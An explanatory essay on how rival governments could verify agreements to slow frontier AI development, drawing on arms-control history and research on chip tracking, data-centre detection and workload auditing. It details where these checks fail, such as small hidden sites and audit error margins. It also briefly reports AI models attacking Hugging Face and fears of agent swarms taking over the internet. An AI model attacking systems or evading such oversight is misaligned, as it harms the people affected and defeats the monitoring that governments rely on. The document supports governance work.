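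Verification also helps the side that is telling the truth. If an American company really paused its AI training, Chinese officials would need some reason to believe it. Without one, those who wanted to keep racing could say, as the KGB did, that the work had moved elsewhere.

Some of the programme's supporters had motives largely unrelated to the United States. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who persuaded Soviet leaders to back it, wanted money for a field in which his country had fallen behind. He reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". An AI laboratory short of funds could make a similar pitch to its country's military.

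Governments have tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Negotiators had a draft by 2001, but the United States rejected it that July. The chief American negotiator said that the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, as the Acronym Institute reported at the time. Compliance and verification are back on the agenda, but NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported in September that negotiators had only five working days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

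The American objection had some force. Bacteria multiply, so no threshold quantity works for them as 8 kg does for plutonium, and a factory growing germs for a weapon can look much like one growing them for a vaccine. Data centres pose a similar problem. A satellite can photograph a large one, but the picture won't show whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one.

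### Missiles under INF and New START

The checks were much stronger in two treaties between Washington and Moscow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each had sent inspectors to confirm it. For 13 years, each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile with a stage very similar to part of a banned one, so the American inspectors could measure and X-ray what left the factory.

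New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, carried by no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries gave each missile and bomber an identification number and exchanged data twice a year. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, their hosts opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two countries completed 328 inspections.

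Both treaties ended more because of politics than because of any failure to count weapons. INF inspections stopped in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia said had a range of less than 500 km. The United States withdrew in 2019, also complaining that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

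These treaties offer some encouragement for AI because hostile governments let each other's inspectors into some of their most secret bases and found ways to prove weapon counts without revealing weapon designs. AI companies would want the same protection for their model weights and training methods.

In other ways, AI may be harder to control by treaty than nuclear missiles. Nuclear missiles have no civilian use, so finding one where a treaty bans it is evidence of cheating, but a data center full of AI chips could have a legitimate civilian purpose. The missile treaties also had only two main parties. A deal between the United States and China could come under the same strain as the INF Treaty if a third country caught up.

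### CoCom and the Western embargo

Western governments tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union because they never expected it to agree to limits on its industry. From 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom kept three lists of restricted goods, covering nuclear items, weapons, and civilian products with military uses.

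CoCom was a weak organisation. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" with no treaty behind it. Members had to agree unanimously on any new restriction, and could then legally ignore it. The permanent staff numbered about a dozen, and the annual budget was roughly $500,000. At first, the United States could put pressure on its allies through a 1951 law that denied American aid to countries selling strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. That threat mattered less once Western Europe and Japan no longer depended on aid.

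The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four huge milling machines for shaping ship propellers. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to find. The rules banned machines that could cut along three or more axes at once, and these had nine. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014) describes how Toshiba Machine got its export licence by telling the Japanese government it was selling a two-axis model to a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines and told its own government a similar story. Toshiba Machine sold four more machines in 1983, disguised on paper as drilling equipment.

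Accounts differ on how the sales were discovered. In one, an employee of a Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. In another, American defence officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. In 1987, more than three years after the first machines had been installed in Leningrad, Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more.

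That was several times what the eight machines had sold for, about $28 million. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, but these figures are doubtful. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American officials contradicted each other on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. The penalty couldn't undo the damage, because no Western official could go to Leningrad and take the machines back. It did lead Japan to tighten its enforcement, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported a year later.

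CoCom also struggled to keep knowledge from spreading. Wrubel cites an estimate that the Soviet Union had illicitly obtained 30,000 pieces of equipment and 40,000 technical documents since the late 1970s. The Soviet Union copied IBM's mainframes and the Apple II, but its computer industry never caught up with the companies it was copying. The embargo and the weaknesses of the Soviet economy may together have kept it behind. It is hard to say how much each contributed, and the same is true of chip controls on China today.

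CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and is weaker still. Under CoCom, a single member could veto another's request for an exception to the embargo. Wassenaar's members agree on a common list of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to sell and to whom. Russia is a member, which makes it difficult to add controls that would hurt Russia, and China has never joined. Since 2022, the United States and its allies have agreed on some of their most important technology controls outside the arrangement.

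### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. To sell mass-market products abroad without much difficulty, companies had to weaken the keys, usually to 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took about eight days to find a 40-bit key used by the export version of the Netscape web browser, using computers at his institute. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys, for which the same method would have needed about 3×10²⁶ times as many attempts.

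Strong encryption had already spread by the time the United States removed most of its export restrictions in January 2000. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote a free encryption program called PGP, and copies quickly appeared on the internet and in other countries. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software. Foreign companies also sold their own strong encryption.

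The export controls on encryption had some effect. For several years, many people outside the United States used weak encryption because it came with their browser, which probably helped American intelligence agencies. But anyone with a serious reason to hide something could get PGP. The policy also weakened security long afterward. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could make modern browsers use them, which put Americans at risk too.

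As with encryption software, nobody can recall open-weight AI models once they are released. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. But Zimmermann could write PGP on an ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes a large data centre, and running it for many users takes expensive hardware. The encryption case suggests that governments have a much better chance of controlling AI before developers release the weights than afterwards.

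### How AI compares

The table separates AI chips from model weights because controlling one is very different from controlling the other. The last two rows are estimates, since no country has yet cheated on an AI treaty.

| What governments tried to control | Countable? | Suppliers | Civilian demand | When cheating pays off | When others find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material (NPT) | Yes, by weight | Few | Large, mainly for power stations | Days to a year after diversion | Within months in North Korea, a decade in Iraq |
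| Biological weapons | No | Very many laboratories | Very large | Years | About 20 years |
| Missiles (INF, New START) | Yes, one by one | Two governments | None | Years | Quickly with inspections, years without |
| Machine tools (CoCom) | Yes, but easy to mislabel | Few companies in several countries | Large | Two to three years | Up to six years |
| Encryption | No | Anyone who can program | Very large | At once | Often at once, but too late |
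| AI chips in data centres | Yes | One to three companies at many steps | Very large | Months | Unknown |
| AI model weights | No | Anyone with a copy | Very large | At once | Perhaps never |

People who want international AI rules usually emphasise the row on chips. Belfield compares frontier AI with nuclear energy because chips are scarce and data centres are conspicuous. On this view, international rules need to cover only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Belfield also points out that the nuclear regime took decades to build, so the absence of an AI equivalent today proves little.

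It isn't clear that AI developers can wait for decades, though, and the row on weights supports the opposite conclusion. Inspectors can count chips, but the danger is the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Plutonium accounting can detect a theft because material is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft.

Strict rules on AI would also restrict valuable civilian uses. Most nuclear power stations use uranium that is too weakly enriched for a bomb, and a country would need months to enrich it further. Inspectors can therefore leave a large civilian industry in place and concentrate on a few enrichment and reprocessing plants. AI has no such gap between civilian and dangerous uses, because the model that helps a company find flaws in its own software could help a criminal find them in someone else's. A company could also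 train a forbidden model on the same chips it uses to serve customers.

Export controls can fail even when there are few suppliers. CoCom's members made most of the world's advanced machine tools, but two companies defeated the embargo with false paperwork. Having few suppliers helps enforcement when their governments all want the rules to work and check what their companies tell them. The governments of today's chip suppliers mostly want the rules to work, but that may change once China has its own chip industry.

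### Catching a cheat in time

The cases differ most clearly in how soon a country benefits from cheating. An agreement can stop a cheating country only if others can detect the breach and respond before that country benefits. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) similarly ask for warnings that arrive before the cheating country has gained a meaningful advantage.

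The missile treaties easily met this condition. If Russia had secretly deployed 50 extra warheads under New START, it would have exceeded the limit by about 3%. The United States would still have had more than enough weapons to retaliate, and could have taken years to respond without losing much. A country with no bomb gains far more from its first one, which is why the IAEA worries about as little as 8 kg of plutonium. The agency raised the alarm about North Korea more than a decade before the country's first test, but other governments never found a response that worked.

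With AI, governments could have very little time to stop a violation. Suppose a project starts an illegal training run that will take three months. Inspectors notice after two months, and governments argue for another four about what to do. By then the model has been finished for three months, and its weights may be in several places. Even a three-month advantage could matter, since the best open-weight model is only about that far behind the closed ones.

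How much a breach would matter depends on how decisive the race is. If the smallest advantage wins everything, even a tiny breach can be worth the risk. If one extra model brings only a modest benefit, cheating on an AI agreement is more like deploying 50 extra warheads, and slow enforcement may be good enough. A country that cheated would still need chips to run the model widely and train the next one, so other countries could retaliate by cutting off supplies. People who expect AI progress to become very fast once AI can do AI research have the most reason to doubt that this would work.

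### Rivals that kept their own programmes

In 1946, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage the dangerous parts of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. The regimes that governments adopted mostly left each country in charge of its own programme. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons and the other members to run civilian reactors. The INF Treaty and New START left the United States and Russia with thousands of warheads each. The Biological Weapons Convention lets every country do defensive research, and the members of CoCom, the Western export-control group, kept competing with each other for customers.

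Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union counts against the claim that nobody can enforce common rules across borders. The two countries were enemies with no court or police force above them, yet they destroyed thousands of missiles and let each other count the rest. They did this without having to merge their missile forces. Each kept to most of the limits because it could check on the other and could walk away if the other cheated.

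However, those treaties mainly restricted what countries owned, while pacing would restrict how fast they learn. New START didn't stop either side from designing better missiles. A closer precedent for pacing is the 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions, which makes it harder to develop new warheads. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for the shock of an explosion. The treaty has never come into force, but in the 25 years after it opened for signature, the only countries known to have tested were India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed it.

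## Could rival governments check each other's AI projects?

Unlike a nuclear test, AI training doesn't set off sensors in other countries. If the United States and China agreed to limit their AI projects, each would need a different way to check that the other was complying.

### Turning "train safely" into a rule

A treaty that told every project to "train safely" would be impossible to verify, because the two governments could argue for ever about what counts as safe. Negotiators would need to replace it with claims that an inspector can find to be true or false. Such a claim could concern compute, location, tests or use:

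- No project trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs without declaring it first.
- Every AI chip above a certain performance is in a registered data centre.
- The model a company is running is the same one that passed the agreed tests.
- A particular data centre only does inference, which means running finished models, and no training.

War on the Rocks, a website about defence and foreign policy, examines a rule of the first kind. Under it, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and carry them out only with monitoring. Both might want this if neither expected a small, temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. The last two claims resemble examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware.

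Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could prove that a model stayed below a compute limit without showing that the limit made anyone safer.

They divide verification into four jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that models and their outputs came from the declared work, and that the models have the required properties, such as passing a test. They also have to account for everything known data centres do, and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

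### How many chips a training run needs

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that during training because it spends much of its time waiting for data. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so in that time the chip does

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 3.5×10²¹ operations.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would therefore need about 29,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), so this run would draw about 29 MW. The site would be large, but it would hold only about one in 700 of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

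The number of chips and the amount of power a banned run needs depend heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements whose outright bans start at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOPs. By the same arithmetic, a run at the lowest threshold needs about 290 chips and 0.3 MW, while one at the highest needs about 290,000 chips and 290 MW.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to train a model. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 29,000 chips today will take about 9,600 next year and 3,200 the year after. Each time a government lowers the threshold to keep up, it has to monitor smaller sites.

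The threefold rate is close to the best-known published estimate. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of 2.8 a year. The plausible range was wide, from 5 to 14 months.

| Compute needed halves every | Chips today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 29,000 | 16,000 | 8,800 |
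| 8 months | 29,000 | 10,200 | 3,600 |
| 5 months | 29,000 | 5,500 | 1,000 |

Epoch AI's data end in 2023, so the rate may have changed since. It could also rise sharply if AI takes over AI research. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies claimed in a July 2026 letter that their companies were close to fully automating that research.

### Counting chips

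The obvious first step is a register of AI chips. Each government would declare how many it had and where they were, and inspectors would count them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately. Inspectors would need access to the data centres, where they would also install cameras to check that no chips left.

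New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it until someone installed it in a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work with today's supply chain and don't think anyone could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

Governments could also use a chip's response times to help verify its location. Computers around the world would send the chip messages and time the replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km from the computer that sent the message. The owner wouldn't have to host a visit and would reveal only roughly where the chip was. However, Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before governments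 could rely on the results.

A register of new chips doesn't help with chips that companies already own. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are attributed to China as a whole, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, but that around a million chips might remain untraced. If one owner had them all, which is very unlikely, they would be enough for more than thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOPs at once.

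### Looking for hidden data centres

Governments can search for data centres by satellite without permission. The most useful clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a fairly small building, but it needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which few buildings of that size have. Smaller sites can use the same sort of cooling as a hotel or a supermarket.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This suggests that satellite detection becomes unreliable below roughly 10 MW, though four sites are too few to establish a firm limit and intelligence agencies may have better methods. In the worked example, if algorithms improve threefold each year, the training run's power use falls below that level after one year. A run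 as large as GPT-4's would already be below it, at about 6 MW.

Electricity records provide another clue, because data centres draw a lot of power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and some large hospitals do too, so inspectors would still have to find out what was using the power. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. An international agency could plausibly visit all of those, but it would have much more trouble with the 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

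A state that deliberately hides a data centre has a better chance of success. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think a site with close to 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of verification do.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the surest way to prevent forbidden training is to switch the chips off. Inspectors can cut the power to a whole site and check that it stays off. But this also stops all permitted work, so most research is about ways to leave the chips running.

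One approach is to have companies log every job their chips run, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each entry would record the type of work, the model and the number of chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). Inspectors could then check whether any missing chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

A data centre that runs 50,000 chips for 100 days uses 120 million chip-hours. The forbidden run in the worked example would take about 69 million. If the company can prove that it spent 60% of its chip-hours serving customers, only 48 million are left, so the run can't have happened there.

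If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an equally capable model would need only 23 million chip-hours after one year. The company would then have to account for 81% of its total, rising to 94% after two years.

Dean and Larsen think ordinary logs wouldn't be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have too much incentive to mislead the auditors. They estimate that extra safeguards could keep the auditors' error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the compute could be diverted undetected, the data centre in the example would just about pass after two years, but a company with a million chips would fail, because 6% of its chips is 60,000, twice as many as the forbidden run needs today.

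The same error would matter much less under a rule about how companies divide their compute. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, a company cuts the share it spends on making AI more capable from 66% to 20%. An auditor whose figures were wrong by six percentage points could still tell that the company had made most of the cut.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that, before any limits are set, companies publish how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. Lifland argues that almost every form of pacing AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on such checks. Even a rule against using a new model inside the company could fail if some of the company's chips were unmonitored.

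### Checking the records

An auditor can check a training log by repeating some of the work. The company saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives the auditor a hash of each copy, a short code that changes if someone alters the file. The auditor later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next on computers that both sides trust, and checks that the results match. Results can differ slightly even when nobody is cheating, so the auditor has to know how much difference to allow.

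If 5% of the intervals in a log are false, an auditor who repeats 60 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 45%, and the auditor would need to repeat about 300 to get back to 95%.

Checking declared work can show that it is genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors could use physical measurements to look for undeclared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, draws while idle, training and doing inference. A monitor trained on the pattern of permitted work raised an alarm when the current didn't fit. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had mixed in with permitted inference, typically within three seconds.

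The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 29,000 chips would produce more than 3,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine the readings from many chips before accusing anyone. They would also need a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, because Kimpson found that bad recordings can undermine the method.

Other researchers want to monitor data instead of electricity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all data that passes between a cluster of chips and the outside world. Auditors could compare the record with what the company had declared, but this wouldn't reveal chips the company hadn't declared.

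Inspectors could make some data centres unsuitable for large-scale training. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, but a chatbot sends its users very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow connections to everything else. Each group could still run a chatbot, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. They think this needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code.

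### Employees and spies

Frontier AI companies employ many people who would know about a large secret project, and some of them might report it. Western governments learned the details of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector.

Governments can pay for this kind of information. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three of them shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid a $415 million settlement for misusing its customers' money. An AI treaty could offer rewards of that size, but an engineer who reported a secret government project to foreigners might go to prison. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview employees regularly, so that people with something to report don't have to find a way to contact them.

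Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and intelligence agencies already spy on each other's countries. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An intelligence agency that presents its evidence to other countries may also expose its source.

### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues combine these methods in a six-layer scheme. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own if governments built it fully.

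| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does, for confidential analysis | Basic versions are common, but treaty-grade versions need research |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but needs new devices and analysis |
| Analog sensors | Check that the declared work adds up to the chips' total activity | Could fit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
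| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Ready, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the other side's help | Already in use, but hard for others to confirm |

Several imperfect layers can be much better than one. If three layers each had a 70% chance of detecting a violation, and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 97% chance that at least one detected it. In practice the failures may well be related, since a state willing to deceive inspectors will probably also pressure its engineers to stay quiet.

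In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. The six layers seem to fit this division fairly well. Interviews are oversight, cryptographic evidence about a training run is proof, and sensors and chip features are infrastructure. Shih and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary, and think it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries would accept.

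The group includes both Chinese and Western researchers, which is encouraging, though they don't speak for their governments. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calling for tests that third parties can repeat and records that reveal tampering.

### How long development would take

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they studied would need years of research. They were more optimistic about one device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

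In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed this device among the methods that needed research and development, along with operation counters inside chips, proofs of training and hardware off-switches. It listed physical inspection, power monitoring and trade data analysis among the methods that were ready. Governments could therefore count chips and watch buildings, but the tools for confidentially checking what happens inside the chips were not ready.

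Since then, engineers have begun to build some of the missing pieces. Amodo is working on a pilot that repeats declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, using network taps to record what the chips did. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures. These projects are useful, but checking a rack is much easier than checking a 29,000-chip data centre owned by a hostile state.

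Governments could make an agreement before all this work is finished. In early December 2026, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. David doesn't claim to be an expert, but the conclusion agrees with the more detailed studies.

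The main disagreement is about which tools to build first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, sees growing interest in tools that would prove that a data centre is only running permitted models. These tools would suit a complete pause on training, but Lui warns against relying on them too heavily because governments may prefer to allow some training within limits. Checking those limits is probably harder, but this approach would require less of the companies.

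### Training that a threshold misses

Large training runs can be split across several sites, and developers are getting better at this distributed training. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors may therefore have to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. A site that size would draw about 5 MW, which seems to be too little for satellites to detect reliably.

A limit on the original training run also misses later improvements. Developers can train a finished model further on difficult problems, connect it to other software or let it work for longer on each answer. One of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban further training above 10²³ FLOPs. By the same arithmetic as in the worked example, 29 chips could reach that limit in 100 days. Nobody could find so few chips by satellite, so enforcement would depend on the chip register and on close monitoring of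 every registered site.

Tests of finished models avoid this problem in principle, because they measure what a model can do regardless of how its developer trained it. But inspectors would have to make sure that the tested model is the one the developer uses. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a sealed environment and certify which program it was, though they may not be secure enough against a government's hackers. Even if the chips were secure, the results would be only as reliable as the tests, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing AI models immature.

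### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Someone who can examine a rival's code, data and model weights can also steal them. A leading company would have good reason to fear that inspections would help its competitors catch up, and its government would also worry about military secrets. In some models of AI races, simply learning that a race is close makes it more dangerous.

The remedy is to let inspectors learn only the answer to an agreed question. For example, they could repeat a company's training inside a small computer cluster that both sides guard, and take away only a "yes" or a "no". Dong points out that cryptography can also prove, without revealing the data, that a computer carried out a particular calculation. Proofs of training, however, are among the methods that still need research.

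The monitoring equipment is another source of suspicion. China might not trust a monitoring feature in a chip designed by an American company, and the United States would feel the same about one from Huawei. Separate sensors and network taps have an advantage here, because engineers from both countries could examine them before installation. Baker and colleagues also worry about monitoring devices that can switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, so that no single government gains control over everyone's computers.

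### What inspectors could check

Governments could enforce some rules despite most of these difficulties. They could register every new AI chip, verify that a known data centre had shut down, or open all sites above 10 MW to inspection. With trustworthy auditors, they could also limit the share of compute that the largest companies use to make AI more capable. For now, they could check fairly well whether large sites were obeying a ban on undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ FLOPs, but the ban would cover less and less of the dangerous training as algorithms improved.

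Limits on small training runs would be much harder to check. So would limits on research into better algorithms, because that research might leave no trace beyond a few files and engineers' memories. A government also can't easily prove that it is *not* doing something. Harack and colleagues (2025) list this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks.

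How soon inspectors noticed a violation would also depend on where it happened. In a registered data centre with working sensors, they might learn about the 100-day run in the worked example on its first day. At a hidden site, they might hear of it only when an employee came forward, perhaps after the run had finished.

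## What agreements between rival projects have been proposed, and what would enforce them?

Proposals for agreements between rival AI projects differ widely in who would stop a violation after inspectors report it, and how. Some rely on companies to keep their promises, while others would let governments attack a rival's data centres.

| Proposal | Rule | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
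|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Keep the company's safety commitments | Outside experts working inside the company | The experts report it |
| Shared capability limits | Don't pass a limit until safeguards are good enough | Not specified | Not specified |
| Certification of countries | Each government holds its own developers to minimum standards | An international organisation that audits governments | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
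| Draft superintelligence treaty | No training above 10²⁴ FLOPs, and no research towards superintelligence | International inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, and eventually force |
| Deterrence by sabotage | No bid for AI dominance | Each country's spies | Cyberattacks, and eventually air strikes |

### Companies that want help slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

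The frontier lab employees didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they said that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. If that's right, the companies need someone to punish cheats. If they are in a stag hunt instead, which would also fit the employees' statement, they mostly need proof that the others are holding back too.

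In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the slowdown should begin. He had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet, and thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

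Under his plan, companies would let outside evaluators work inside their offices, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea of slowing down (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

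### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for its competitors, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that they would monitor how much AI research the company's AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its first evaluators.

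Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for an agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business, whereas an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) that such audits would be voluntary and under the company's control until companies settle and publish the details.

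In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests that market pressure could help with enforcement. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. This pressure might well spread evaluators through the industry. It seems less likely to make companies slow down, because a company that falls behind may also lose customers and staff.

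The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for advanced AI. The six were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). They promised internal controls, audits and board supervision (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

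### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from making deals that harm their customers. An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to delay their next models could look like such a deal, even if they made it for safety reasons.

Regulators have some reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. Each company could avoid the expense as long as none of the others installed them first. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt and promised to stop. AI companies would be delaying a dangerous product rather than a safety device, but a court would have to rely on the companies' own account of which they were delaying.

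Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need the government's help, including waivers from antitrust law. There is a precedent in the US government's use of the Defense Production Act in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety, which is true of anything a company does by itself. The companies could also avoid much of the antitrust problem if the government set the limit, since each would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

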